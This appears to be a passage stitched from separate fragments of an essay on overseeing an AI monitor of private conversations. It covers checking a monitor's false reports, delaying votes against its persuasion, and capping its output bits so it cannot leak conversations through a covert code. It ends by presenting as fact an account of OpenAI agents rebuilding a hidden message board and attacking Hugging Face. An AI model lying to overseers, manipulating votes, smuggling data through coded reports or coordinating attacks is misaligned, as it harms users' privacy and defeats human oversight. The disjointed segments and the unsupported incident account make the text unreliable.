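Independent evidence directly addresses false claims by the monitor. If the monitor reports that it missed three plots because it could not read stored files, someone else should check that the plots existed and that the files would have revealed them. The checker should not rely on a summary from the monitor or one of its copies. The drawback is that another person has to read private material.

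The evidence for delay is weaker. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. These results do not show what a week's wait would achieve, but they favour the nerve-agent monitor's annual renewal, provided the monitor cannot make its case again just before the vote, because most of the effect of last year's arguments should have worn off by then. A shorter delay still gives holders time to check claims and talk to each other. Delay is no use in an emergency, so a persuasive monitor would have a reason to describe its requests as urgent.

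### Slower and easier to notice

The barriers still limit what a capable monitor can do. A monitor allowed to write a 600-character explanation could copy out a short conversation in a single report. If fixed forms, sorting and fixed timing left it only 8 bits a day, the same text would take 600 days, which is longer than its twelve-month mandate. It would also need a reader who knew the code. To get a wider mandate instead, it would have to make false claims in writing to several people, and its request would stay in the log even if they refused.

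Limiting a monitor's output protects small secrets much less than large ones. At 8 bits a day, the monitor could identify one conversation out of 10 million in three days. A monitor that aims to protect a customer only has to answer "no" when it should flag a conversation, so in that case random checks of unflagged conversations matter more than any limit on its output.

Even when misconduct is easier to notice, the response still has to be effective. On 4 July, the OpenAI agents' heavy use of the shared service caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages the agents had left there, and approved a restart of its experiments on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents in the new tests had built another message board, and three days later hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face.
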